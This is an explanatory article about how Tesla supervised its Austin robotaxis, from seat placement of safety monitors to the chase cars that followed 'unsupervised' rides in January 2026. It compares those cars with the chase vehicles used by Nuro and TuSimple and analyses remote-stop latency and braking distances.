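# The chase cars that followed Tesla's "unsupervised" robotaxis in Austin

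## How Tesla supervised its Austin robotaxis before January 22, 2026

Tesla Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service that the electric-car maker Tesla opened in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025. Customers order a trip in an app, and a Tesla Model Y driven by software picks them up. For the first seven months, a Tesla employee called a safety monitor sat in the front on every ride, watched the road and could stop the car if the software made a mistake. On January 22, 2026, Tesla began giving some rides with no monitor aboard. Passengers' videos soon showed black Teslas driving behind those robotaxis, and people began arguing over whether Tesla had removed its supervisors or moved them to another vehicle.

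The robotaxis run a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla also sells to ordinary owners. The name covers both driver assistance and automated driving. FSD as owners use it is driver assistance, or Level 2 on the scale of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). The software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road and has to catch its mistakes. In automated driving, the software does the whole job, including getting the car to a safe stop when something fails, so nobody needs to watch. Level 4 is automated driving within set limits, such as a mapped area or tolerable weather. Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes a Huge Move to Appease Regulators* gives as an example the taxis of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Tesla puts its two products in different categories. In its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report to US securities regulators, Tesla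 tells investors that the driver of a customer's car "is responsible for remaining fully engaged in the driving operation". Its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), written for police and fire crews, describes the robotaxi as having an "SAE Level 4 automated driving system".

### The monitor in the passenger seat

On an earnings call in January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, spoke of launching in Austin with "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving", Fortune (2025) reported. The launch in June was small and careful. Tesla invited the riders, most of them influencers friendly to the company, and charged them $4.20 a trip. The cars kept to part of southern Austin and ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. Riders could not sit in the driver's seat, according to Smart Cities Dive, and no employee sat there either. The monitor rode in the front passenger seat. Hetzner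 (2025), in *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times*, reported that a screen in Tesla's command center showed 112 rides and 499 miles for the first day, and that it was unclear what influence, if any, the monitors had over the car.

The monitors in Tesla's robotaxis had some control over the cars. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, reported just before the launch that they would have buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. A video by the investor Dave Lee later showed a monitor using one of these buttons. Lee's robotaxi was turning toward the curb to drop him off while a UPS truck reversed into the same space, and the software did not react to the truck. According to Futurism, the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen and the car stopped in time.

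The evidence for another control, on the passenger door, is more circumstantial. Riders noticed that monitors kept a hand over the button that opens the door in an ordinary Model Y. Some Tesla owners pressed the same button in their own cars while FSD was driving, and nothing happened. Aregay inferred from this, in *Elon Musk Responds to The Suggestion*, that Tesla had turned the button into an emergency brake for its robotaxis. Musk answered a joke video on the subject with laughing emojis and no explanation. Tesla's plan for first responders gives the inference some support, because it lists opening a cabin door among the actions that make a robotaxi leave its self-driving mode and park. But Tesla wrote those instructions for crews who want to keep a stopped car from moving off, and the plan does not cover how a car at 35 mph would respond to the door button.

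A monitor whose car was stuck could also ask for remote help. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reprints a federal crash report in which a monitor asked for help and a remote employee then took over the driving.

Acting alone from the passenger seat, the monitor could only command the car to brake or pull over, and could not control how it steered while stopping. A person in the driver's seat can use the wheel and pedals to brake lightly instead of fully, steer around an obstacle, or accelerate out of a junction before cross traffic arrives.

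Stopping was the right response to a reversing truck, but it is a poor one in other situations. On the opening day, the former podcaster Rob Maurer was riding in the back of a robotaxi when it began a left turn, abandoned it and swerved back, briefly driving in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. No car was coming, and the software steered the robotaxi back across the line. If the monitor had pressed the stop button at the wrong moment, the car would have stopped on the wrong side of a double yellow line, and the monitor would have had no steering wheel to move it with.

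Something similar happened on another trip, when a robotaxi carrying people from the investment firm Ark Invest failed to complete a left turn and got stuck in traffic. The monitor had to get out in the road, walk around to the driver's door and drive the rest of the way. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* argued that the incident showed Tesla had "absolutely no reason" to seat its monitors on the passenger side except appearances.

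Electrek's broader claim is too strong, because a monitor who can only stop the car cannot quietly correct its driving. A trip that ends without a stop is therefore a better test of the software than one in which someone may have adjusted the steering. Tesla may or may not have had this in mind. Electrek is right that a person in the driver's seat can do more to prevent a crash than a person beside it. How much that matters depends on speed, and at first the service kept to slower surface streets.

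### The driver's seat, from September 2025

On September 1, 2025, Tesla extended the service to highways, and riders began to find an employee behind the wheel. ArenaEV reproduced a post from a rider whose Austin robotaxi arrived that way that day. Tesla's Robotaxi account on X soon explained that monitors sat in the driver's seat "only" on trips that involved highway driving, as a "self-imposed cautious first step", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla explains why Robotaxis now have safety monitors in the driver’s seat*. This makes engineering sense because a car that stops in its lane annoys the people behind it on a city street but can kill somebody on a highway. A stop command therefore offers little protection at highway speeds, and the supervisor needs the wheel.

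A rival explanation for the monitor's move to the driver's seat was Senate Bill 2807, a Texas law on driverless vehicles that took effect the same day. The law created a state permit system and required companies to file emergency plans for first responders and to show that a car could reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, for example by pulling over safely. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* argued that the move made the robotaxi a Level 2 system again, which let Tesla keep operating without meeting the Level 4 requirements. Gizmodo also read the move largely as a response to the law.

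A system's automation level describes what the company built it to do, and the company may still have a human supervise it until it trusts the software enough. Electrek's argument partly assumes that at Level 4 "there can be no human oversight". But by Electrek's own earlier account, Waymo tested in Austin for six months with a safety driver in the car and for six more without one before it opened to the public. Removing the driver did not turn a driver-assistance system into an automated one. Tesla was already calling the robotaxi Level 4 in its plan of August 21, when monitors were riding in every car.

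The matching dates fit both explanations, but knowing which trips the move covered could help distinguish them. If Tesla moved the monitors because of the law, it should have put one behind the wheel on every trip, since neither outlet described a law that treats highways differently from city streets. If the reason was highway speed, monitors on city trips should have stayed where they were.

The published accounts disagree on exactly this. Gizmodo's September article described the relocation as general, and Gizmodo (2026) repeated in January that Tesla had moved the monitors to the driver's seat "back in September". Briefly's *Elon Musk says Tesla is now testing driverless robotaxis*, a news digest from December 2025, has the opposite: since June the Austin cars had "always included a human in the passenger seat". Neither version survives a look at what people wrote at the time. The September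 1 post rules out "always". And several later statements make little sense if every monitor had been behind the wheel since September:

- In December 2025 Musk promised robotaxis with nobody in them, "not even anyone in the passenger seat", as The American Bazaar reported.
- On January 22, 2026, Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* referred to "the usual safety monitor in the front passenger seat".
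- The same month Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, wrote that the monitor sat in the passenger seat in Austin and in the driver's seat in San Francisco, where Tesla runs a sister service.

The best single piece of evidence that monitors sat in both the driver's and passenger seats comes from David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast who rode repeatedly in Austin in the last week of January, hoping to get a car with no monitor. After 42 rides, he posted that he had just had his fifth in a row with the supervisor in the driver's seat. Some of his earlier rides must have had the monitor on the passenger side, because he would have had no reason to count five in a row if all 42 had been the same. Gizmodo, however, took the post to mean that all 42 cars had someone behind the wheel.

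Tesla's own account is the best supported. Monitors in Austin continued to sit in the passenger seat on most trips, but from September 1 they took the driver's seat on highway trips. Moss did not say whether his run of five trips used a highway, so Tesla may by then have been putting monitors in the driver's seat in town as well.

### Empty cars in December

On Sunday, December 14, 2025, an X user posted a video of a Model Y driving through Austin with nobody visible inside. Musk replied, "Testing is underway with no occupants in the car." Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* treated the exchange as fulfilling an earlier promise to remove the monitors by the end of the year. Gizmodo pointed out that the test cars carried no passengers, and InsideEVs reported that the cars open to paying riders still had supervisors aboard. Some people who saw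 the video immediately ordered a robotaxi to check whether the monitors were gone, and found one in the car.

A test with nobody aboard puts no passenger at risk, but it can still endanger a cyclist in the next lane. This was also the first time in the Austin program that no one in the car could press a stop button. The video could not show whether anyone was watching remotely.

Ten days later Musk wrote on X that a Tesla with no monitor aboard had driven him around Austin the previous Sunday while he sat in the passenger seat. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, posted a video of a similar ride, according to EVBase (2025). The cars again had people in them, but the riders were insiders, and Musk was apparently sitting where a monitor would normally sit. Electrek later judged that Musk had kept his end-of-year promise only for employee tests and internal rides, which seems fair.

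### The announcement of January 22

On January 22, 2026, Musk posted, "Just started Tesla Robotaxi drives in Austin with no safety monitor in the car." In the same post, he congratulated the AI team and invited engineers to apply for jobs. He also shared a video of the empty driver's seat, filmed from the back by a passenger who, according to Claims Journal (2026), was a former Tesla AI engineer. Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% that day.

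Elluswamy's post gave more detail. He wrote that rides without monitors were "now publicly available in Austin" and that Tesla was beginning by adding "a few unsupervised vehicles" to the cars already in service. The rest of the fleet kept its monitors, and the share of cars without them would grow over time. *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin* (Awan, 2026) printed the full statement, which contains no number. Tesla's update to investors six days later was no more exact. *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (Tesla North, 2026) summarized it as a removal of monitors from customer rides "on a limited basis".

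The fleet was small. Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University, had reverse-engineered Tesla's app to track the cars. Electrek reported that he had found 32, usually with fewer than ten running at once. "A few" of those could mean two or three cars on the road, and Moss had not found one after 54 rides.

On a typical city trip, the employee Tesla removed on January 22 could stop the car and call for help, but would have had to get out and walk around the car to drive it. A substitute outside the car would need much less equipment to do the same job than to do the job of someone in the driver's seat.

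Both posts left open the possibility that employees were supervising the cars from outside. Musk's sentence described only the inside of the car, so it would be true even if an employee was watching from an office or another vehicle. Elluswamy's word, "unsupervised", ordinarily implies more, but he used it to distinguish these cars from the ones "with safety monitors", so it may mean only that the monitor's seat was empty. Neither man mentioned remote staff or a second car.

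## What the videos showed and what reporters inferred

That same day, passenger Joe Tegtmeyer, a Texas drone operator and devoted Tesla fan, pointed out the second car in a video he posted on X of what he called his "first unsupervised" robotaxi ride, which he took alone in the back seat. When a black Tesla Model Y comes into view behind the robotaxi, he tells viewers that it is a chase car and adds, "I think they're using that for validation." According to *Tesla Robotaxis now drive without safety monitors in Austin. Or do they?* (2026), Creative Collaboration's repost of a Mashable article, the black car followed the robotaxi throughout the ride.

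In engineering, validation means checking that a system does what it should under real conditions. Tegtmeyer offered the word as a guess, and nothing in the remarks reporters quoted suggests Tesla had told him what the car was for. But he is a good witness that the car was there, because as a fan celebrating the ride, he had little motive to invent a detail that made it less impressive.

Mashable also reported that Musk and Tesla both reposted the video, in which a passenger points out one of the black cars. Landymore's Futurism article, *There's Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi*, was right that Musk's announcement left the cars out, but "secretly" doesn't fit well with Musk and Tesla sharing footage of one.

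The clip in Musk's announcement came from another rider, the former Tesla engineer who posts as TSLA99T. It shows the car stopped at a red light, according to Gizmodo (2026). Tesla North's *Don't Touch the Wheel* (2026) adds that someone in TSLA99T's video tugged on the steering wheel. The screen displayed a warning not to touch it, the wheel did not control the car, and the car appeared to start pulling over as the tugging continued. So a passenger could not have replaced the missing monitor by grabbing the wheel. Neither outlet mentioned a car following TSLA99T, but a camera pointed toward the dashboard would not have caught one, so the clip doesn't show whether a car was following.

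Tesla North also knew of other videos, some covering whole rides from the moment an empty Tesla pulled up, and again did not mention a second car. Hawkins's launch report for The Verge, *Tesla is finally doing unsupervised robotaxi rides*, did not mention one either. These omissions are weak evidence about whether a second car was there, since a reporter looking at the empty front seats had no particular reason to check the rear window.

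SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* discusses an unnamed X user's 14-minute video of a complete ride. SlashGear judged it "impossible to verify" from the footage alone that the car was driving without supervision. Even a video that shows an empty driver's seat can't show what someone in another vehicle is able to do to the car.

Musk told investors on January 28 that the unsupervised trips were "randomly selected paid rides", according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Yet the two passengers whose videos drew the most attention on the first day were a former Tesla engineer and a well-known fan. This could have happened by chance, because fans take more rides than other people and post more of them. Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was giving previews to loyal influencers, and asked the company whether any paying customers had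 taken unsupervised rides and whether chase cars had followed them. The visual evidence that reporters cited for the January chase cars comes from posts one man made on a single day.

### One chase car or two

Reporters gave different numbers of cars in Tegtmeyer's footage. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* describes two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind. Landymore describes two black Teslas behind a single red robotaxi. Mashable describes one robotaxi and one black Model Y.

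Landymore's version is the weakest. Landymore credits Electrek but describes only one robotaxi, whereas Electrek had put the two black cars behind two robotaxis. Landymore also quotes Tegtmeyer as calling both vehicles "a chase car", though the singular doesn't fit. Landymore probably looked at the footage, since the robotaxi's color does not come from Electrek's article, but could easily have missed a second robotaxi that was only briefly in the frame.

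The other two accounts can both be right, because Mashable was describing one passenger's trip while Electrek was counting every car in view. The two outlets may also have watched different clips. Readers commenting on *Elon Musk claims Tesla Robotaxis are now driving without safety monitors* (Martins, 2026), which reposted another version of the Mashable story, linked to two posts by Tegtmeyer as evidence of chase cars. The posts' ID numbers on X encode when they went up, 12:51 and 1:44 p.m. in Austin. One reader cited the earlier post for "a chaperone vehicle" and another cited the later one for "chase cars". That would fit a second pair of cars appearing only in the later clip, but the evidence is weak. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* for The Drive, also wrote of "chase cars" but linked to the earlier post.

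The evidence best supports the reading that one black Model Y followed Tegtmeyer's robotaxi for the whole trip. *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) and BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* also describe a single chase car. A second robotaxi plausibly had its own chase car, since Tesla had put "a few" of these robotaxis into service, but the clearest description of such a pair is Electrek's. Electrek and Mashable both counted one chase car per robotaxi.

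It is less clear how many of the other rides were followed. Electrek wrote that the robotaxis spotted without a monitor "were all being followed", but its account covers only two cars. A day later, McDee (2026) went further in *Tesla stock jumps on "Driverless" claims, but video reveals a different story*, writing that a black Tesla was behind "every single one" of the robotaxis, based on the same video. Musk said on January 28 that Tesla had stopped using a chase car as of about the day before, which confirms that the company had been using them but not that they followed every trip.

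### How the story spread

Other outlets also noticed the chase car. Levin's article for InsideEVs is timestamped 5:34 p.m. Eastern on January 22, less than four hours after the earlier of Tegtmeyer's two posts. Levin wrote that a chase car "appears" to follow the taxi in one rider's video, and did not cite Electrek. TechCrunch was about as cautious in its launch report, as quoted by a poster in the Motley Fool investing forum thread *Tracking Tesla's Progress on Autonomy and Robotics*.

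Electrek wrote that the black cars "undoubtedly" had safety monitors in them who were ready to intervene. It also updated its first report of the day to state as fact that there were monitors in the trailing cars. Mashable was more careful. Its article, as reposted by Creative Collaboration, calls it "very possible" that the car carried people ready to step in, but says it is hard to make any definitive statement because neither Musk nor Tesla had explained the car.

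Several outlets took the story from Electrek, and the wording tended to harden as they retold it:

- Gizmodo's first article on the chase cars, which DIY Haven (2026) reposted, credits Electrek and starts out cautiously: Tesla had "seemingly" moved the monitor to another car. A few paragraphs later this has become "the fact that safety monitors are still involved". Gizmodo also wrote of "multiple videos", but the only one in the repost is Tegtmeyer's.
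- Hurd was open about having learned of the chase cars from Electrek. The headline in The Drive nevertheless had the robotaxis accompanied by "Cars Full of Safety Monitors". That implies several people in each car, when nobody had reported seeing even one.
- McDee had the black cars carrying the monitors "who used to sit inside the Robotaxi", as if someone had recognized the same employees. The article embeds Tegtmeyer's post and otherwise follows Electrek's argument closely, down to the complaint that Musk had claimed to have solved autonomy every year for six years.

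The outlets that did not cite Electrek mostly hedged. BGR wrote that the monitors "may" be trailing behind and that nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was doing. SlashGear thought it was no great leap to assume the cars were there to intervene, and reasonably made clear that this was an assumption.

Before Tesla acknowledged the chase cars, the reporting on them originated with Tegtmeyer, and the firmest statements about monitors inside the cars came from Electrek's interpretation of Tegtmeyer's video. A reader of all these articles could easily have mistaken them for independent confirmation of one another.

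None of the outlets above cited a sighting from after January 27, but some accounts place the chase cars in early February. The dates may also have become confused as the story spread. SlashGear, writing in the week after the launch, described the chase cars in the present tense, and Hurd expected the monitors "to remain in tow" for as long as the software needed human help. Someone who read either article in February could reasonably have concluded that the chase cars were still running. A dated video from that month would contradict Musk's account of when they stopped.

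### Who was in the chase cars

Electrek had been less sure about very similar footage from shortly before the service opened in June 2025, which showed a driverless Model Y in Austin with a second Tesla following it. Electrek wrote then that the second car "likely" held a remote operator who could take control or use a kill switch to stop the Model Y. In January it wrote "undoubtedly" instead, although none of the reporters who described Tegtmeyer's video mentioned being able to see into the car behind.

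Parts of Electrek's inference are well supported. Somebody was almost certainly in the black car, if only to drive it. The car was also Tesla's, since Musk later spoke of it as something "we" no longer had. Sending a second car for a whole trip is an expensive way to run a taxi, so Tesla must have wanted people close to the robotaxi for some reason. Electrek asked why the company would do this if the software were ready to work alone, which is a good argument that the people were there in case something went wrong.

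The videos are weaker evidence of what the employees in the chase cars could have done. An employee might have had a button that stopped the robotaxi, or might have been recording the software's mistakes or waiting to collect a stranded passenger. In each case, a passenger in the back seat of the robotaxi would have seen the same black car through the rear window.

Tegtmeyer's guess doesn't settle this, since a crew checking the software could also have had a way to stop the car. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, did use the word on the January 28 call, when he told investors that the company was "still doing a lot of validation testing". But he was explaining why the robotaxi business's revenue and cost per mile were not yet meaningful, and he did not connect the testing to the chase cars.

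Electrek said the people in the black cars were "undoubtedly" supposed to intervene if necessary. That was probably right, but the footage was not enough to be certain.

There is even less evidence for the kill switch. In the *Tracking Tesla's Progress on Autonomy and Robotics* thread, one poster wrote "I suspect" that Tesla had moved the monitor to the chase car and supplied a remote kill switch. Another post further down presents the switch as fact. A reader commenting on the Martins repost also presented it as fact, citing only a link to one of Tegtmeyer's posts.

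An article in Tomorrow's World Today describes a crew and its equipment, but it also quotes Musk telling investors on the call that "the safety monitor is a bottleneck". MarketBeat's full transcript contains no such statement, and the word "bottleneck" appears only in an investor's question.

No reliable report shows the people in the chase cars, gives their number, or identifies anything they were holding. The number matters because a person alone in a car would have had to drive it while using any equipment.

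Tesla did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment on the first article. Gizmodo noted, in the DIY Haven repost, that the company had not had a working public relations department for years. Investors had submitted a question about chase cars for the January 28 call, but Tesla's head of investor relations, Travis Axelrod, skipped it without reading it aloud, describing the subject as one "which we already covered." By then, Musk and Elluswamy had told investors only that nobody was following the robotaxis anymore.

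## What a chase car can do for a driverless car

The people in a chase car could record how the driverless car behaves, signal it to stop, protect it from the traffic behind, or reach it quickly if it crashes or gets stuck. One crew could do several of these jobs on the same trip. Most require little more than a car and a driver, but signaling the driverless car to stop requires a link to its software. Electrek assumed Tesla's crews were there to do that, though Tesla did not describe their work. Other companies have described their chase cars' work, mostly to police and regulators. Tesla had also sent a car behind a driverless Model Y in Austin seven months earlier.

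### Chase cars before January 2026

On June 10, 2025, twelve days before the robotaxi service opened, an X user filmed a Model Y with a Robotaxi decal and nobody in the front seats. According to Carscoops, the ten-second clip shows the car waiting for pedestrians to cross and then turning off Congress Avenue with another Model Y close behind. Singh wrote in *Driverless Tesla Robotaxi Spotted on Camera in Austin* that the second car had a driver but no Robotaxi logo, and thought Tesla was keeping a safety vehicle nearby for its last tests.

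Electrek's *Tesla driverless robotaxi spotted in Austin for the first time* guessed that the second car held a remote operator or a kill switch because of latency, the delay between an event on the road and a remote person's response reaching the car. Tesla had advertised that week for engineers to build a remote-driving system with as little latency as possible, and Electrek reasoned that a trailing car could solve the problem. That is a reason Tesla might have wanted a kill switch in the second car, but it isn't evidence that there was one. The clip does show that Tesla had already had a second car follow a driverless one before January, though the driverless car in January carried passengers.

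Nuro, a California company, could not put a monitor aboard its small delivery vehicles because they had no room for a driver. In 2018 its first model, the R1, began carrying groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona, on neighborhood streets with a 25 mph limit. Phoenix New Times' *Nuro Tells Police How to Stop Unmanned Vehicles in Arizona* describes the guide Nuro wrote for the Arizona police. According to the guide, a "safety chase" vehicle would usually follow the R1. It would look ordinary but could "monitor, evaluate, and serve as a backup control platform for R1". An officer who wanted to stop the R1 was supposed to pull over the chase vehicle, whose operators would then bring both vehicles to the side of the road. An operator could also hand over the insurance papers, and the chase vehicle carried tow hooks.

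Nuro also had human backup in its offices. In *Petition for Exemption from Certain Provisions of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard*, Ferguson (2018) told US regulators that remote operators could take control of the company's next model at any time. The signal would travel over several independent cellular connections, and Nuro would route the vehicle around areas with poor coverage. So a company that can control a vehicle remotely may still want people following it on the road.

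TuSimple, which developed driverless trucks, used a convoy when it ran a heavy truck through Arizona at night in December 2021 with nobody in the cab. According to the company's press release, which Produce Blue Book reprinted, a survey vehicle drove more than five miles ahead to look for trouble. An "oversight vehicle" trailed the truck and could bring it to a safe stop. Police followed half a mile back. Tucson Weekly's *Lifeless in the Fast Lane* gives a slightly different order, with a TuSimple van half a mile behind the truck and an unmarked police vehicle last.

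If the van really was half a mile back, its crew could have seen little of the truck in the dark. They would have needed data or video from the truck to know when to stop it. This setup could have worked well for a failing sensor, which shows up on a screen, but much less well for a truck drifting toward the car beside it. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that no human controlled the truck remotely during the test, so TuSimple apparently could have stopped the truck but did not need to.

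Nuro and TuSimple both said publicly that their chase crews could stop the driverless vehicle. This suggests that a stop command is normal for a chase crew, but two companies are a small sample, and neither had anyone aboard the driverless vehicle, so the backup had to come from outside. Tesla was in the same position in January after it removed the monitors, and it also had passengers to protect.

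It is unclear when either company stopped using chase cars. Nuro's guide for Arizona already allowed for trips without one, because it gave police a hotline to call if no chase vehicle was present. Phoenix New Times questioned when the chase vehicles might be dropped, but Nuro did not return its messages. Nuro was still using them a year later, when it was preparing to deliver for Walmart in Houston, according to TechYes' *Nuros driverless delivery robots walmart houston* (2019). In a later plan for Texas, Nuro tells anyone dealing with a crashed driverless car to call a hotline, and promises to send a member of its operations team to the scene. This looks like a replacement for the chase crew, but Nuro gives no date for the change.

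Heavy Duty Trucking reported that TuSimple made six more driverless runs after the first, for a total of more than 550 miles. FreightWaves' *TuSimple completes 39-mile driverless run in China traffic* reports that a safety vehicle still followed the company's truck on that run in 2023 but did not intervene. Both companies therefore kept using chase vehicles, at least on some trips, for a year or more. By Musk's account, Tesla dropped its January chase cars after about five days. The comparison is a little unfair to Tesla, because it had by then carried passengers for seven months with monitors aboard.

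### What each job requires

Recording is the job that needs the least equipment. A robotaxi saves video from its own cameras, but they cannot show how the car looks from outside, such as how wide it swings in a turn or how closely other drivers crowd it. A second Model Y can film this with its own cameras, and somebody inside can take notes. The black cars in the January videos could do this without modification. That fits Tegtmeyer's guess that Tesla was using them for validation, though nobody has reported seeing footage or notes from one.

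A chase car can also protect the robotaxi from behind with little equipment. A car that brakes for no obvious reason is easy to run into, and a chase car takes the place of a driver who might not be paying attention. If the robotaxi stops in a lane, the chase car can stop behind it with its hazard lights on. Road crews use large vehicles with flashing signs for this. Reporters described Tesla's chase cars only as black Teslas, with no indication that the company had equipped them as barriers, so protection may have been a side benefit. The chase car also takes on part of the danger, since another driver can still hit it, and it stops protecting the robotaxi once someone cuts in between them.

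Sending a stop command takes more. The crew needs a device that can send it, the robotaxi needs software that will accept it from outside, and the two need a connection. There is some evidence for each of these at Tesla:

- The robotaxi's software could already take a stop instruction from a person, because the monitors had a button for it.
- Tesla staff could reach the car from outside. In its plan for first responders, Tesla invites police to phone and ask for a car to be immobilized, and lists a Tesla representative among the things that can switch off its self-driving mode. The plan does not say whether staff can do this while the car is moving.
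- Musk said in June 2025 that the cars were unmodified Model Ys, as Electrek reported. If that was still true in January, they had no special radio receiver, and a stop command would probably have used the car's ordinary data connection.

Tesla could probably have put these together easily, but no one has shown that it did. Other companies' practice doesn't settle the question, because some deliberately leave such a command out. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked driverless-vehicle companies how their remote staff worked. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the trucking company's design does not allow remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator. This keeps hackers from taking over a truck, but it would also keep a chase crew from stopping one. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave a similar answer about its own staff.

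Tesla's March 26 reply to the senator lists several commands that its remote staff can send, including a short nudge forward or back and a change of destination, but not an emergency stop. The omission is weak evidence that the chase cars had no stop command, because Tesla offered the list as examples and was describing office staff two months after the chase cars had gone. According to the reply, office staff connect to a car only after its software or a rider requests help, so they can't help with a mistake that the software has not detected. A chase crew watching from behind might notice such a mistake.

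The designers of any stop link must also decide what the robotaxi should do when the link fails. If it keeps driving, the passengers lose their backup and may not know it, but if it stops, it can be left standing in traffic wherever the signal is weak. For connection problems in general, Tesla chose something close to stopping. The car flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, according to the company's plan for first responders.

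A chase car's last job is to reach a robotaxi that has crashed or cannot move. The monitor in the Ark Invest car had done this by walking around to the driver's door. With no monitor aboard, Tesla's options were slower. Its remote staff could try to move the car at very low speed. If that failed, a uniformed officer could hold identification up to a camera on the car and ask Tesla for access to the controls, or a tow truck could take the car away. After a collision, the car was supposed to stay put until Tesla's field team or the first responders had finished with it. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on stopped driverless cars, objects to relying on police and firefighters because they have more important things to do, and suggests remote help as one way to spare them.

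A chase crew can reach a stopped robotaxi in seconds. To move it, the crew needs a way to unlock and drive it, such as a phone with the right access, and preferably two people. An employee working alone would have to leave the chase car stopped in the road while moving the robotaxi. Nobody has established how many people were in the black chase cars, so it is hard to say how well their crews could have done this.

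Rescue alone is a poor explanation for how closely the black cars followed the robotaxis in the January videos, even if the crews would have done it when necessary. In a small service area, a few employees parked at sensible places would be cheaper and could reach a robotaxi nearly as quickly. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that it may send nearby field staff when it cannot solve a problem remotely. From half a mile away, TuSimple's van could have reached its truck in about half a minute at highway speed. Following closely makes more sense when the crew needs to see the car, whether to record it or to judge when to stop it, or wants to keep other traffic from driving close behind it.

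### The view from behind

The two front seats of a robotaxi differ much more in their controls than in their view. A person in either seat can see the road ahead, read the touchscreen and hear a passenger shout. The driver's seat also has mirrors set to show the traffic behind.

Someone in a chase car is well placed to notice a robotaxi wandering out of its lane, or a motorcycle coming up fast beside it. They would have trouble seeing a child step out in front of the robotaxi, because it blocks their view, and the part of the road it hides gets wider with distance.

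Suppose the chase car stays 11 meters behind the robotaxi and the follower sits 2 meters behind the chase car's front bumper, so the follower's eyes are 13 meters from the robotaxi's tail. Now take a point 20 meters beyond that tail, roughly 15 meters in front of the robotaxi's nose and 33 meters from the follower's eyes. There, a robotaxi 1.9 meters wide would hide a strip 1.9 × 33 ÷ 13 = 4.8 meters across, which is wider than a traffic lane. The follower can see something through the robotaxi's windows and can see tall objects over its roof. But the strip covers the road where a late stop does the most harm, and a monitor in either front seat of the robotaxi would have had a clear view of it.

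When the chase car drops back, the car ahead hides less of the road and the chase driver has more room to brake, but other drivers are more likely to pull into the gap. No following distance solves both problems, because moving closer to keep other drivers out hides more of the road.

Traffic lights are a worse problem for the chase car. If the robotaxi crosses on yellow and the chase car stops for the red, a one-minute wait puts the robotaxi up to 900 meters ahead at 35 mph. A stop command sent over the cellular network would still reach the robotaxi, but the crew could no longer see when to send one. The crew could run the light to keep up, but that would be illegal and dangerous. A company could instead have the robotaxi wait for the chase car or give the crew live video, but nobody has reported that Tesla did either.

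Two earlier mishaps in Austin suggest what a chase car can and cannot do. When the UPS truck reversed toward Dave Lee's robotaxi, both vehicles were near the curb, and someone in a chase car might well have seen the truck and stopped the robotaxi in time. When Rob Maurer's robotaxi swung into the oncoming lane, someone in a chase car would have seen it clearly but, like the monitor in the passenger seat, would have had no good command to send. The chase car therefore restores some of what Tesla lost by removing that monitor, but very little of what a person in the driver's seat could do.

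Someone in the chase car probably could not also have steered the robotaxi at city speeds. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) cites earlier studies that recommend a delay of less than 170 milliseconds for remote driving and find that it becomes difficult above 300 and hard to sustain above 400. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* reports trouble even at 150 to 250 milliseconds, because drivers lose track of exactly where the vehicle is and have to compensate mentally. In a road test over a 5G phone network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the network and the steering system together sometimes took 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). Tesla later told Markey that it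 capped direct remote control at 10 mph.

Stopping a car remotely is much less demanding than steering it. The person sends the command once and does not have to keep correcting it, so a delay makes the car stop later but does not make it weave. If the people in Tesla's chase cars had any control over a moving robotaxi, a stop command is the kind they were most likely to have.

### Stopping from 35 mph

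A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels at full speed before the brakes take hold, plus the distance it travels while braking. The braking distance equals the car's speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. At 35 mph (15.65 meters per second), with firm braking of 6 meters per second squared, the braking distance is about 20 meters.

The braking rate and the delays in this first estimate are assumptions. If a person inside the robotaxi needs 1.0 second in total to see the danger, act and get the brakes working, the car stops in about 36 meters. If a follower with a radio link needs 1.8 seconds, the robotaxi stops in about 49 meters, which is 13 meters, or nearly three car lengths, farther.

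Measurements suggest that remote driving puts too much strain on the radio link. *End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* splits the total delay for a remote driver into the time for video to reach the screen, the network's round-trip time, and the reaction time of the person and the vehicle. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) notes that testing the video alone misses the time between a command and the vehicle's response. For someone inside the car, the only delay is the reaction time. Someone in a chase car can watch through the windshield and needs no video, so only the command has to cross the network.

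*Braking Distance and Reaction Time Unchanged Across Hand-Use Conditions in Healthy Volunteers* found median brake reaction times between 0.68 and 0.72 seconds in 33 people. The volunteers knew they were being tested, and an employee in the fifth hour of a shift would probably be slower. The volunteers also used a brake pedal. A monitor who has to press a button on a touchscreen may take longer, unless their hand is already over it.

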